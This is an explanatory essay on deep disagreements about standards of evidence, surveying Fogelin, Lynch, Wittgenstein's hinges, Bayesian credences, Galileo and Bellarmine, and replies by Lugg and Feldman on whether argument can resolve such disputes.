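# Disagreements about standards of evidence, and whether dialogue resolves them

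## What it means to disagree about standards of evidence

People who disagree about a fact sometimes also disagree about what would count as evidence for it. Two neighbours who disagree about whether the bus runs on Sundays can check the timetable. But if one of them thinks timetables are worthless and relies on dreams instead, the timetable won't settle the dispute, because they also disagree about how to find things out. Philosophers study such disagreements in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, and psychologists study them too. Some philosophers think argument can resolve a disagreement about standards, and some think it cannot. Others suspect that many apparent disagreements about standards are misunderstandings.

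An *epistemic standard* is a rule, often unstated, by which a person judges what counts as evidence and how much it supports a claim. An *epistemic principle* is such a rule put into words. The philosopher Michael Lynch, in *Truth and Freedom*, uses the term for any principle about what it is rational to believe. One of his examples is that if something looks a certain way in normal conditions, you have some justification for believing it is that way. Another is that deduction from true premises is a reliable way to form beliefs. People rarely state such principles until somebody rejects one.

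### The age of the Earth

In the usual example, also from Lynch, two people dispute the age of the Earth. One relies on a holy book. In the retelling in *What's So Deep about Deep Disagreement?* (Thomas, 2022), the other relies on fossils and on techniques like radiometric dating, which works out a rock's age from the decay of its radioactive elements. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) names the two Henry and Richard. Henry, an evangelical Christian, believes that the Earth is at most 6,000 years old and that scientists have been misleading everyone about it. His neighbour Richard, an atheist, thinks it is vastly older. Henry tells Richard that he is unjustified in denying scripture, and Richard tells Henry the same about denying geology and evolutionary biology.

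Ranalli also states the principle behind each position. Richard's is roughly that beliefs about the distant past should fit the historical and fossil record, because it is the most reliable guide. Henry's is the same, but with the holy book in place of the record. Both men reason correctly from their principles, so neither can win by pointing out a logical error.

Kappel (2012), in *The Problem of Deep Disagreement*, follows Lynch in calling a dispute *deep* when the parties disagree about both the facts and the best way to get evidence about them, and have no way to settle the question of method that is independent of the dispute. Many disputes over method are easy to settle. Two geologists who disagree about whether a certain mineral gives reliable dates can date the same rock by another technique that they both trust. No such independent check exists for what Lynch calls a *fundamental*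 principle, one that any defence ends up presupposing. The principle that sense perception is reliable is a likely example, because to check your eyes you have to look at something, touch it, or listen to someone. Defending a source of belief by relying on that same source is called *epistemic circularity*.

Henry's trust in his holy book may not be fundamental in this sense, though the example makes it look that way. He may trust the book because his parents and his pastor do, and because he thinks people should generally believe those who know. Richard thinks that too. He has never dated a rock himself, and he takes the word of geologists. Bondy and Godden (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on disagreement, summarise a paper by Paul Simard Smith and Lynch which allows that people can share a rule with a blank in it (believe the recognised authorities on ___)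 and fill in the blank differently. Bondy and Godden themselves treat depth as a matter of degree, measured by how far down two people have to go to reach common ground. By that measure, Henry and Richard may have more in common than either would guess.

### Four sources of dispute

Henry and Richard could disagree for reasons other than differing standards, the simplest being that they have different information. Ranalli contrasts the creationist case with that of a couple working out a restaurant bill. Johnny thinks it comes to $20 and Maria thinks $22, but he changes his mind once she shows him the figure on the bill. If Henry had never heard of radiometric dating, and had changed his mind when Richard explained it, their dispute would have been of this sort.

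Now suppose Henry knows all about dating methods but doesn't trust them. In one version of Ranalli's case, he thinks radiocarbon dating is unreliable because evil forces are using it to deceive people. (Radiocarbon dating reaches back only about 50,000 years, so it can't date the Earth, but that is far enough to conflict with Henry's view.) Here Richard and Henry differ in their epistemic standards. Henry will see any laboratory result Richard presents as more of the same deception.

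Differences in word use can also make people seem to disagree. Suppose that when Henry says "the world is 6,000 years old", he means the human world, the span of history since Adam, and would accept Richard's age for the rock underneath. The two could then argue all evening without disagreeing about geology. Philosophers call this a *verbal dispute*, one that arises wholly or partly because the parties use a word in different senses.

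People can also disagree about values. Henry and Richard might agree about the age of the Earth and still fight about whether the local school should cover creationism, because one cares more about parents' wishes and the other about the science syllabus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disagreement about what to believe from disagreement about what to do, where there is no equivalent of suspending judgement. A doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient can suspend judgement on the question, but putting off the surgery is still a choice about treatment. Likewise, the school either covers creationism or doesn't. Disputes over values can also be deep. Ranalli imagines two people who both think moral intuition is the basic way to find out moral truths, yet disagree about whether persons have moral status, so the standard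 of evidence they share doesn't settle their dispute.

Real disagreements mix these, and the topic alone isn't enough to tell how. Ranalli describes two people who disagree about whether a particular rock is more than 6,000 years old. If one judges by the rock's minerals and the other by where it was found, this is an ordinary dispute and little is at stake. If Henry and Richard had the same argument, it would be a proxy for their disagreement about the Earth.

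Differences of standards and differences of meaning are particularly hard to tell apart from inside a conversation. Suppose Henry says there is no evidence for an old Earth, and Richard thinks fossils are evidence for one. Henry may use "evidence" only for eyewitness testimony. In that case, the two may agree that nobody was there and that the fossils make a great age more likely, and disagree only about whether to call the fossils evidence. Or Henry may mean the same thing by "evidence" as Richard does, and think fossils don't provide any. Richard hears the same sentence in both cases and will probably respond by citing another fossil, which Henry will find irrelevant. Richard will find it just as irrelevant when Henry cites a verse of scripture. When their best arguments fail, both may be tempted to conclude that the other is stubborn or unintelligent. To learn which kind of disagreement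 they have, they would have to agree on how to use the word and then see whether they still disagree.

Some philosophers doubt that the line between standards and meanings is sharp. Matthew Shields, whose essay Bondy and Godden also summarise, treats deep disagreements as clashes over how to understand certain basic concepts. On his view, much of what looks like a difference in standards is a difference in meaning. Thomas is more sceptical still, and argues that "deep disagreement" does not name a single kind of thing and that philosophers should drop it as a technical term. We can take this worry seriously and still keep the four sources, but it is a reason to ask what is causing a particular dispute before asking how deep it goes.

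### Degrees of belief

So far Henry and Richard have either believed or disbelieved a claim. Much of the research on disagreement instead uses *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain thinks rain is as likely as not. Two people can disagree even when both think rain is likely, if one has a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.95.

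Evidence should move credences, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the move. It needs two ingredients. The *prior* is the credence a person holds before the evidence arrives. A *likelihood* is how probable that piece of evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. The rule is easiest to use with odds, where a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood if the hypothesis is true ÷ likelihood if it is false)

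Suppose two people both start with a credence of 0.2 that the Earth is far more than 6,000 years old. (Richard's would be much higher and Henry's much lower, but giving both people the same prior isolates the effect of standards.) A laboratory then reports that a rock is two billion years old. The first person trusts dating methods, and thinks such a report has a probability of 0.9 if the Earth is old and 0.1 if it is young. The report therefore multiplies her odds by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, which raises her credence to 9/13, or about 0.69.

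The second person shares Henry's view of laboratories. He thinks they report enormous ages with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The report therefore multiplies his odds by one, and his credence stays at 0.2. Both people had the same prior, read the same report and applied the same rule correctly.

In Bayes' rule, a difference in standards of evidence shows up mostly in the likelihoods, which are how probable each person thinks the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Two people differ in information when one has updated on a report the other hasn't seen. They differ in meaning when they use the same sentence to express different hypotheses, and so assign their probabilities to different things. Values aren't part of the rule and come in only when somebody has to act.

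The second person doesn't violate Bayes' rule, which governs how someone moves from old credences to new ones but leaves open whether the starting point was any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point without numbers. Jack, who lives in a creaky old house with three cats and two dogs, hears a bump in the night and unreasonably decides that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder must be downstairs. His inference is sound, but his conclusion is still unreasonable because it rests on an unreasonable belief. Evidence could still change Henry's likelihoods, though, since they rest on a belief about laboratories, and he could in principle learn more about those.

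### Three meanings of "resolved"

In the simplest sense, a conversation resolves the dispute if Henry and Richard come to agree. Researchers who measure credences can look for *convergence*, where the two people's credences move closer together. Convergence is easy to observe, but it doesn't show that reasons caused it. Lynch remarks that a big stick or a bribe is probably the quickest way to get someone to accept your principles. Two people can also converge on something false. A resolution in this first sense is *rational* only if reasons brought about the agreement.

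"Resolved" can also mean that each party ends up with the attitude that reason requires. Ranalli distinguishes a weak rational resolution, in which both parties believe as they should even if they still disagree, from a strong one, in which believing as they should brings them into agreement. What reason requires depends a lot on who the other person is. An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning on a question as oneself. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, sets out the view that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight. If you have a credence of 0.4 that last year's holiday was in Italy, and your equally reliable partner has 0.8, then on this view you should both move to 0.6. If one peer believes a claim outright and the other disbelieves it, both should suspend judgement, on the same view. Other philosophers think that a person can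 reasonably stand firm, at least in some cases.

Henry and Richard are probably not peers in the sense this advice needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between thinking someone is as likely as you to be right about a question and thinking they would be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. I might think Taylor is as likely as I am to be right about global warming, because she knows and respects the same expert consensus, but also think that if she turned out to deny it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that I was right and she was wrong. Danny and Janice are peers even when they disagree. They are students who know from long experience that when their answers to a maths problem differ, each is right 40 per cent of the time and both are wrong the remaining 20, so Danny has no reason to assume the mistake is Janice's. Richard may admit that Henry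 is as clever and honest as he is, but he won't treat Henry as Danny treats Janice, because he thinks Henry's method is hopeless. Henry thinks the same of Richard's method. A disagreement about standards therefore tends to become a disagreement about who is whose peer, and then the two cannot agree on whether the advice for peers applies to them.

A conversation can also succeed in a more modest way, when each party comes to understand exactly where they disagree. In a later essay, Kappel describes someone who has reached this point. She sees how her view depends on her wider perspective, and that a person with the other perspective will have to reject it. She can also explain, to her own satisfaction, why that perspective would lead someone into error. She therefore understands her opponent completely but feels no pressure to change her mind. Such understanding is valuable, especially for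 people who must go on living alongside each other, but it can leave everyone as confident in their own beliefs as before.

Whether dialogue resolves these disagreements depends on which of the three is meant, and the same conversation can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Philosophers who seem to contradict each other have sometimes answered different versions of the question. Robert Fogelin, who introduced the idea of deep disagreement in 1985, held that argument cannot resolve such disputes. Richard Feldman replied, as Thomas recounts, that suspending judgement is also a kind of resolution. Both could be right, because even if no argument would bring Henry and Richard to agree, there may still be an attitude that each of them ought to take.

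## The case that argument cannot resolve these disagreements

People who teach reasoning usually assume that careful argument can settle a dispute if both sides are patient and honest. Fogelin (1985) denied this in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, published in the journal of the informal logic movement, whose members teach students to assess everyday arguments. In *Deep Disagreement Reexamined*, Turner and Campolo (2005) still called his claims "radical and shocking". They asked what would become of the field if he was right, and thought that most of their colleagues had avoided responding to him directly.

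### Fogelin's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. To argue is to offer grounds that the other person ought to find compelling. Grounds can compel only people who already share many beliefs and preferences, and some procedures for settling disagreements.
2. In some disputes, the two sides clash over that background itself.
3. In those disputes, neither side has grounds to offer that the other ought to find compelling. The conditions for arguing are missing, even if the two go on exchanging what look like arguments.
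4. So argument cannot resolve such disputes, and only non-rational persuasion is left.

Fogelin supports the first step with the example of a shopping trip. A driver says he is taking a certain road so that he can pick up the fish last. His passenger wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. Either remark could end the discussion, but only because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, which neither would think to mention. People who disagree also need a shared way of settling questions of fact. If two baseball fans disagree about which player hit more triples last year, they can look it up in the record book. If somebody asked why they should trust record books, the fans would dismiss the question as bizarre.

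Even an insult like "pig-headed" depends on common ground. It means that someone is resisting reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. Richard may want to call Henry pig-headed, but if Henry really doesn't share the standards by which fossils count as evidence, the charge is false.

For the second step, Fogelin has to separate deep disagreements from ones that are only heated or endless. Two people might argue at length without agreeing because one of them is slow to understand, and an impartial spectator could see which one. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. They disagree because they start from different *framework propositions*, his term for the commitments that make up the background.

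Fogelin's first example is abortion. Two people can agree about when a fetus develops a heartbeat and brain waves, and even that human life is sacred, yet still disagree about whether the fetus is a person. Neither biology nor moral principles that apply only to persons settle that. Fogelin sees the appeal of bringing the hidden commitments into the open and arguing about those instead, but he thinks this would expose a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support each other, rather than a single proposition that the two sides could examine by itself. For example, one side might say that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg at or soon after conception and, when asked why anyone should believe that, point to a tradition that rests on revelation and faith.

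Fogelin thinks people with different systems can still discuss some subjects sensibly. He imagines a man who considers it impious to conserve natural resources, because doing so denies that the second coming is imminent. The same man might be an expert on short-term leases, and you could have a sensible discussion with him about those.

The second example is affirmative action quotas, which reserve jobs or university places for members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Opponents call quotas unfair because they help some people whom prejudice never harmed and burden some who never gained from it. Defenders reply that prejudice was aimed at black people as a group, so the group has a claim against the white majority. Both sides could accept the same history and statistics. Fogelin thinks one side assumes that only individuals have moral claims, while the other assumes that groups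 can have them too. He admits he sees no way to decide between them.

His own endnote makes this example less convincing. He writes that, in his experience, everyone sees some force in the argument from individual rights, while many see little in the argument from group rights. If he is right, the defenders of quotas accept their opponents' principle and add a second one. An opponent can then ask them how the two fit together, which is an argument from common ground. It might not end the dispute, but the conditions for arguing seem to be met.

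Dale Turner and Larry Wright separate two claims in the last step. The modest claim is that argument cannot resolve some disputes, and the radical claim is that no rational means can resolve them. Turner and Wright defended the modest claim but were not convinced of the radical one. Ranalli points out that the radical claim follows from the modest one only if exchanging reasons is the sole rational way to resolve a disagreement, which it may not be. For example, a person who lives for ten years among people of another faith might reasonably drop some of his old beliefs about them without anyone having argued him out of them.

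Fogelin wondered, only half seriously, whether teachers of logic should keep quiet about the limits of argument, as the Pythagoreans supposedly did about their discovery that the square root of two is irrational. A student might ask why people shouldn't start with persuasion if they must fall back on it in the end. Fogelin answered that in a normal argument people claim to be using grounds that both sides accept, and others can hold them to that claim.

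### Privileged propositions or missing common ground

*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) compares two readings of Fogelin. Most epistemologists take his point to be that framework propositions have a special status that puts them beyond rational argument. On this reading, argument could not resolve a disagreement over a framework proposition even between two people who agreed about everything else.

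Scholars who study argumentation tend to read Fogelin as making a more ordinary point. On their reading, no proposition has special status, but people need common ground to argue, and some pairs of people have too little of it. This reading fits Fogelin's wording, since he writes that argument becomes impossible *to the extent that* its context becomes less normal. It also makes the impossibility practical and a matter of degree.

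The common-ground reading is more plausible but supports a weaker conclusion. Hardly anyone denies that arguing is harder with someone who shares few of your assumptions. But the reading doesn't specify how few are too few for argument to work, and two people may share more than they have noticed. Henderson thinks the best-known reply to Fogelin, from Richard Feldman, doesn't address this version because it targets the special status of framework propositions. The pessimist has a much stronger case if any commitments do have that status, and Fogelin relied on Wittgenstein to argue that they do.

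### Hinges and the end of reasons

In *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the last year and a half of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares some of our commitments to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. A *hinge commitment* is something a person takes for granted so that doubt and inquiry can take place. Two of his examples are that there is a brain inside his skull and that the table is still there when no one sees it.

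In another example, which Ranalli quotes, Wittgenstein is on the telephone with a friend in New York, who says that his young trees are in bud. This convinces Wittgenstein about the trees, and he asks whether he is also convinced that the Earth exists. It would be odd to say that the call gave him evidence for that, because he had to take the Earth's existence for granted before he could treat the call as evidence about the trees.

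Wittgenstein also imagines a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to know that the Earth had existed long before his own birth, and Wittgenstein asks whether Moore could prove this to the king. He doesn't deny that Moore might convert the king, but says it would be a special kind of conversion, in which the king came to see the world differently.

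Fogelin relies most on a passage near the end of Wittgenstein's notes. Most of us think we have good grounds for guiding our actions by physics. Wittgenstein asks us to imagine meeting people who consult an oracle instead. If we called them wrong, we would be judging their practice by ours. He writes that when people hold principles that cannot be reconciled, each calls the other a fool and a heretic. He would give the other man reasons, but he doubts how far they would go. He adds that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", and gives the example of missionaries converting natives.

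Fogelin takes "persuasion" here to mean something other than argument. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden and Brenner discuss whether the view is Wittgenstein's and use some of his cases to describe what they call rational persuasion. They conclude that argument is crucial in both deep and normal disagreements but has a different role in each. The missionary example doesn't settle the matter, since missionaries have used schools and medicine as well as threats.

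Philosophers who accept hinges also disagree about what hinges are. *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) describes the options. Crispin Wright thinks we can be rationally entitled to trust a hinge without evidence for it. Duncan Pritchard thinks hinges are outside rational assessment because nobody can, strictly speaking, believe them. Others think hinges are neither true nor false. A pessimist needs one of the last two views, because if people can be entitled to their hinges, it makes sense to ask whether Henry is entitled to his. But if hinges are neither true nor false, it is hard to say what two people with different hinges disagree about.

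A hinge can also lose its exemption from doubt. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* describes a man who has just had surgery on his hands. Normally he takes it for granted that he has hands, but now he may have to look. "Exempt from doubt" therefore seems to describe a commitment's role at a particular time, and the same commitment may be open to question later. Pessimists can fairly reply that the man settles his question by relying on his eyes and his doctors, so he is only depending on other hinges. But this doesn't show that any particular hinge, such as Henry's trust in his holy book, will always be exempt from doubt.

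### Why defences of a basic principle go round in circles

Michael Lynch's version of the argument uses epistemic principles instead of hinges. The difficulty he finds would arise even if every principle were true or false and open to assessment. Lynch (2010), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, counts a disagreement as deep when it meets four conditions, which Melchior quotes. The parties share an epistemic goal, such as finding out the truth. Their principles recommend different methods, which can produce incompatible beliefs. No further principle that both accept would settle the matter. Each side can justify its principle only by an epistemically circular argument.

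The circularity in Richard's reasoning appears if Henry keeps asking him why. Richard says a rock is two billion years old, based on the amounts of uranium and lead in it. Henry asks what those have to do with age. Richard says uranium turns into lead at a known rate. Henry asks how anyone knows the rate was the same before there were people to measure it. Richard answers that physicists have found it steady for as long as they have measured it, and that methods using other elements give matching ages.

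All of Richard's answers use what people can observe today as a guide to a past that nobody observed, which is the step Henry doubts. Richard could say that such reasoning has a good record, and he could prove it for recent events by dating lava from eruptions that people witnessed and wrote down. Henry can accept those results and still refuse to extend the method to a time without witnesses. To show that it works there too, Richard would need ancient dates that it got right, but he can know those dates only by the same kind of reasoning.

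Henry's circular argument is shorter. He believes the Earth is young because his holy book implies it, and he trusts the book because it is the word of God. If Richard asks how he knows that, Henry may answer that the book says so, or that its prophecies came true. The second answer is no more independent than the first if he knows only from the book that the prophecies were fulfilled.

Lynch described the general problem in a 2012 newspaper exchange with the physicist Alan Sokal. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes much of it in *How can we justify science?* (2012), on Why Evolution Is True. Someone who must defend a method can keep citing further methods forever, argue in a circle, or admit that the method has no ground. Lynch added that we can't travel back in time to see who is right about the distant past. Coyne objected that we can settle such questions, since we can show that fish evolved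 before mammals. But we show this with fossils, so his objection would satisfy Richard but not Henry.

A circular defence of this kind doesn't contain an obvious mistake. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, examine one for the senses, called a *track-record argument*. Suppose you list a thousand beliefs you formed about your surroundings by sight, all of them true, and conclude that your eyes are generally reliable. That conclusion isn't among the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the way that "God exists because God exists" is. The trouble is that you relied on your eyes to establish that those beliefs were true.

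William Alston, the philosopher whose work Lynch and Silva discuss, thought an argument that sight is reliable could justify its conclusion even if its premises came from sight. On his view, you can be justified in believing what you see without first proving that sight is reliable, so you can use those beliefs as premises. But Alston also admitted that this won't help anyone who is unsure whether sight is reliable and wants to find out. You can only tell this person that if sight is reliable, you have a good argument that it is.

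Lynch and Silva build on this to make what they call the Challenge Argument. They argue that to defend a basic principle against a challenger, you must give the challenger a reason for it, meaning something they would recognise as a reason if they reasoned consistently from their own principles. But only circular arguments can show that a basic principle is true, and a challenger who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the premises of those arguments. So nobody can defend a basic principle against a challenger with evidence that it is true.

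Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. If someone thinks laboratories would report enormous ages whatever the truth, a hundred such reports don't change his credence, so a track record made up of them can't persuade him.

Lynch and Silva add a stranger case to show that people with absurd methods can use track-record arguments too. Susan trusts her senses in the usual way. Whenever Sally seems to see something, she concludes that it isn't there and that she is in the Matrix, the simulated world of the film. She gets by because she acts as if the things she sees were there. When Susan says that a lake is beautiful, Sally replies that it is only a beautiful illusion. Susan can list all the times her method was right, but Sally can use her own method to make a similar list, which will look just as good to her.

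Susan might now become less confident that her senses are reliable, and Lynch and Silva don't think anyone could blame her. This is a problem for Alston's view. If her circular argument still justifies her belief, and she justifiably believes that it does, then withholding belief looks like a kind of hypocrisy, because she thinks she has good reason to believe. Lynch and Silva take this as some reason to doubt that circular arguments can justify their conclusions in the middle of a deep disagreement. If they are right, the circularity weakens Susan's case for Susan as well as for Sally. But their argument depends on excusing Susan's loss of confidence, so it won't persuade a reader who thinks she should simply ignore Sally.

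### Three kinds of deep epistemic disagreement

Lynch's principles and Fogelin's frameworks cover slightly different disputes, so Paul Simard Smith and Lynch distinguish three kinds of deep epistemic disagreement by where the parties diverge.

In a *sub-principle* disagreement, people share a principle but apply it from different positions, as Henry and Richard do if they differ only over which authorities to believe. Simard Smith and Lynch also imagine two brilliant students of logic who both think you should believe whatever you validly deduce from what you know. One studied with L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected the general law that either a statement or its negation must hold, and the other with Timothy Williamson, who accepts it. Williamson's student offers a proof that uses the law, and Brouwer's student doesn't think it is a proof. Each knows the other's arguments and has answers to them.

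A *principle-level* disagreement is about whether a principle is true. Two philosophers with similar educations might disagree about whether induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, is reliable, even though they mean the same thing by the question. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that any evidence for induction shows only that it has worked so far, and that we need induction to conclude that it will keep working.

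In a *framework-level* disagreement, the parties understand whole networks of concepts differently, including concepts like "reason" and "evidence". Simard Smith and Lynch put Fogelin's disputes in this category. People who argue about abortion differ over a principle or two, but they also have different ideas of what a person is and of what could count as finding out. Some critics doubt that this is real disagreement, since the parties may only mean different things by their words. Simard Smith and Lynch suspect that differences in meaning on this scale are not trivial, though they allow that the parties might be able to argue normally once they had defined their terms.

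They think that in all three cases neither side can persuade the other by epistemic reasons alone, meaning reasons that bear on what is true. This claim is least convincing for the first kind of case. They grant that the two logic students, or the pupils of a religious and a scientific school, could agree if one of them came to trust different authorities, so the deadlock holds only as long as each person's position stays fixed. But whether argument can change whom someone trusts is a large part of the question. A pupil might discover, by standards she already has, that her teacher has misquoted his sources for years. Victoria Lavorerio is sceptical of tracing these disputes to a fundamental epistemic difference, and Melchior, like Thomas, would give up the term "deep disagreement".

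### Galileo and Bellarmine

Most of the cases so far are invented, but philosophers have also argued over a real one. In the 1610s Galileo argued that the Earth moves around the Sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, held that Scripture describes a moving Sun and a stationary Earth, and he counted this as evidence about the heavens.

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty saw no neutral standard by which Galileo had been more rational than Bellarmine, who brought Scripture into astronomy. Most people today would call Bellarmine unscientific because the Bible isn't a scientific source. But that judgment relies on a division between science and religion. Rorty thought this division emerged later, partly because Galileo's side had won, so nobody could have appealed to it at the time.

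Paul Boghossian replied in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that Bellarmine didn't have a separate set of standards. Bellarmine used his eyes to see whether the Sun was shining, and presumably also to read his Bible. He thought the heavens were a place some distance above him, so he needed a reason not to count observation as evidence about them too. If he thought he had evidence that the Bible was the word of God, he and Galileo disagreed about that evidence, not about basic standards. If he trusted Scripture over his eyes on this one subject for no reason, his system was arbitrary and not a serious rival to Galileo's.

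The historical record mostly supports Boghossian. In 1611 Bellarmine looked through a telescope and asked the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome whether Galileo's observations were sound. In a letter of 1615, he wrote that if someone demonstrated that the Earth moves, the Church would have to rethink its reading of the biblical passages that seem to deny it. Galileo told the Grand Duchess Christina of Tuscany that the Bible is never false when people understand it correctly. Both men therefore accepted Scripture and observation as sources of evidence. Bellarmine was not foolish to find the proof incomplete, since a moving Earth should make the nearer stars appear to shift over the year, and no astronomer managed to measure that shift until 1838.

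Galileo and Bellarmine still disagreed about how strong an astronomical proof must be before it overrides the plain wording of Scripture. That is a disagreement about standards of evidence, and neither man could settle it by pointing out that they both relied on their eyes. Boghossian's reply works against the claim that the two had no standards in common, but it doesn't show that their common standards were enough to settle the disagreement.

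Sokal made a similar point about present-day creationists in the exchange with Lynch. He argued that they judge evidence like anyone else when they sit on a jury, but add the principle that one particular book is infallible. We can therefore ask them how this principle fits with their others, and why they apply it to this book when ordinary scholarship suggests that people wrote it decades after the events it describes. This is probably Richard's best argument. Henry can answer that the book takes precedence when it conflicts with ordinary evidence, but he then has to explain why, and Richard knows how to check some of the reasons he might give, such as claims about witnesses or fulfilled prophecies.

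### Relativism or only deadlock

*Epistemic relativism* is the view that a belief is justified only relative to some system of standards. If neither Galileo nor Bellarmine can justify his system to the other without arguing in a circle, then neither system seems better justified, and relativism can look like the natural conclusion. *Belief beyond reason* defends what its subtitle calls a radical relativist hinge epistemology, and attributes deep disagreements to different hinges. Others who accept hinges resist relativism, including Pritchard in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*.

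The argument for relativism has a gap. I may have better reason to believe something than you have to deny it, even if I can't prove it to you. Alston thought a reliable source could justify beliefs even for people who couldn't prove that it was reliable. Philosophers who hold views of this kind are called externalists, and *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* notes that for them a deep disagreement may be nothing worse than an unfortunate failure of communication. Susan can't convince Sally that there is a lake, but there may well be one, and Susan may know it. The argument for relativism works only if we also assume that nobody is better justified than an opponent unless they can show it in terms the opponent accepts. This assumption is demanding, and the pessimists' case about argument doesn't need it.

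A sceptic could start from the same deadlock and conclude that everyone should suspend judgement, so the deadlock doesn't favour relativism over scepticism either. But suspending judgement can mean giving up many beliefs. *Deep Disagreement, Epistemic Norms, and Epistemic Self-trust* (Barker, 2023) gives an example. Connie believes that Covid-19 was created in a laboratory, because she prefers explanations in which somebody intended what happened. Her colleague Tessa has no such preference and goes by what most scientists think. If both gave up their rules because they disagreed, they would have to give up most of the beliefs they had formed by them, and Connie's rule covers everything from plane crashes to elections. Barker also separates the question of whether deep disagreements are irresolvable from whether they force us into relativism, since answering one needn't settle the other.

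Even if relativism were right and Henry and Richard were each justified by their own standards, the Earth has one age, so at least one of them is wrong about it.

So the pessimists' case supports only the conclusion that disputes end in deadlock when the parties have actually run out of shared principles. Lynch never claimed more than this. He and Silva deny that the Challenge Argument leads to any interesting scepticism. Their worry is largely civic, because a society that has to decide what to put in its textbooks needs some agreement about how to find out the facts, and its members owe each other reasons.

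In his exchange with Sokal, Lynch looked for those reasons in the practical uses of observation and experiment. He argued that they help us build bridges and cure diseases, and that almost everyone can use them. Coyne replied that everyone can appeal to religious dogma too. Lynch could answer that Henry and Richard both use observation every day, while only Henry uses the book. That might persuade Henry to accept laboratory evidence in a courtroom, or even in a school syllabus, without changing what he believes about the age of the Earth.

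## The case that argument can resolve them

Fogelin's critics agree with him that some disputes are very hard to settle, but they think reason can still help when people's standards clash. Some think people can build the missing common ground while they argue. Others think people already share more than they notice, and still others think reasoning can show people what they should believe even if they never agree. These are different kinds of resolution, and only some of them would lead Henry and Richard to agree about the age of the Earth.

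### Building common ground

Fogelin held that people need shared beliefs before they can argue. In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, Lugg (1986) thought that, outside the simplest cases, people instead come to share beliefs by arguing.

Lugg also thought Fogelin had confused having enough in common to argue with having enough in common to settle the matter. If two people can't even argue, they are talking past each other, which isn't the fault of logic. But people on both sides of the disputes over abortion and quotas have argued for years, sometimes at a very high level, and still haven't agreed.

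Such people can retreat to neutral ground, setting aside every disputed belief and reasoning only from what both sides accept. Lugg thinks this ignores most of what each side has to work with. A person can also show that her own view has strengths her opponent hadn't seen, or that his has weaknesses, and she may find faults in her own position that she has to repair. She can stand her ground without begging the question, so long as she brings new reasons instead of just repeating the ones he has already challenged. In 1986, Lugg saw no satisfactory way to settle the dispute over quotas, but he thought people might settle it later, and that recent debate had already moved them towards a position both sides could live with.

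Turner and Wright, whom Godden and Brenner quote, answer that "everything rests on how much is shared to begin with". If two people share too little, one of them has to change his whole background of understanding, and Turner and Wright think this is different from weighing reasons against a stable background. Barris (2018) adds that Fogelin's point applies to the resources his critics rely on. A hidden weakness, for example, is only a weakness by some standard. Richard may think it counts against Henry's book that nobody can test its claims about the creation, and Henry may see nothing wrong with that.

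Lugg anticipated this sort of complaint and replied that he never assumed debaters could always force a decision, or that they would use only considerations their opponents already accepted. Henderson describes a proposal by Dana Phillips that would help Lugg's case. Phillips proposes that people can argue productively without shared beliefs or preferences if they share a commitment to certain procedures of argument. Two people who agree only that an objection deserves an answer can still make considerable progress.

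It is also hard to know in advance that two people share too little. D. M. Adams, whose paper Godden and Brenner summarise, argues that people can find out whether a dispute is deep only by exhausting the ordinary ways of settling it, so they should carry on as if it were ordinary. Chris Campolo thinks this is risky because people who reason together without a shared practice to rely on, and happen to succeed, will mistake their luck for skill. Adams's advice still seems right for Henry and Richard, who have tried very little so far.

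For instance, Richard could look for a weakness that Henry would recognise as one. People get the figure of 6,000 years partly by adding up the ages in the genealogies of Genesis, but the ancient Hebrew and Greek versions list different ages, and the totals differ by more than a thousand years. To choose between them, Henry would have to ask which manuscripts are older and what mistakes copyists tend to make. Richard accepts those methods too, so they would gain some common ground. Lugg's approach could therefore lead to agreement in the full sense, brought about by reasons. But changing the figure by a thousand years would still leave it far short of billions, and Lugg offers no guarantee that they would get any further.

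### Suspending judgement

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman says that a dispute can be rationally resolved when there is some way of presenting the arguments and evidence to which the rational response is a resolution. This doesn't depend on whether a good discussion would actually bring the parties to agree, because stubborn people would hold out against any evidence and pliable people would give in to bad arguments.

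Feldman also counts suspending judgement as a resolution. Suppose you and I disagree about who won baseball's 1955 World Series. I show you a trusted encyclopedia that supports me, and you show me an equally good one that supports you. We have both seen both books, so it doesn't matter which of us read which one first, or that I have bet money on the answer. We should both suspend judgement until we find a reason to distrust one of the books. Feldman says this resolves our *disagreement* but not the *issue*.

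He sees no reason to treat framework propositions differently. People can work out what follows from the claim that groups have moral standing, compare it with similar claims and weigh the objections to it. Their evidence will then support the claim, count against it or be neutral, and they should believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement accordingly.

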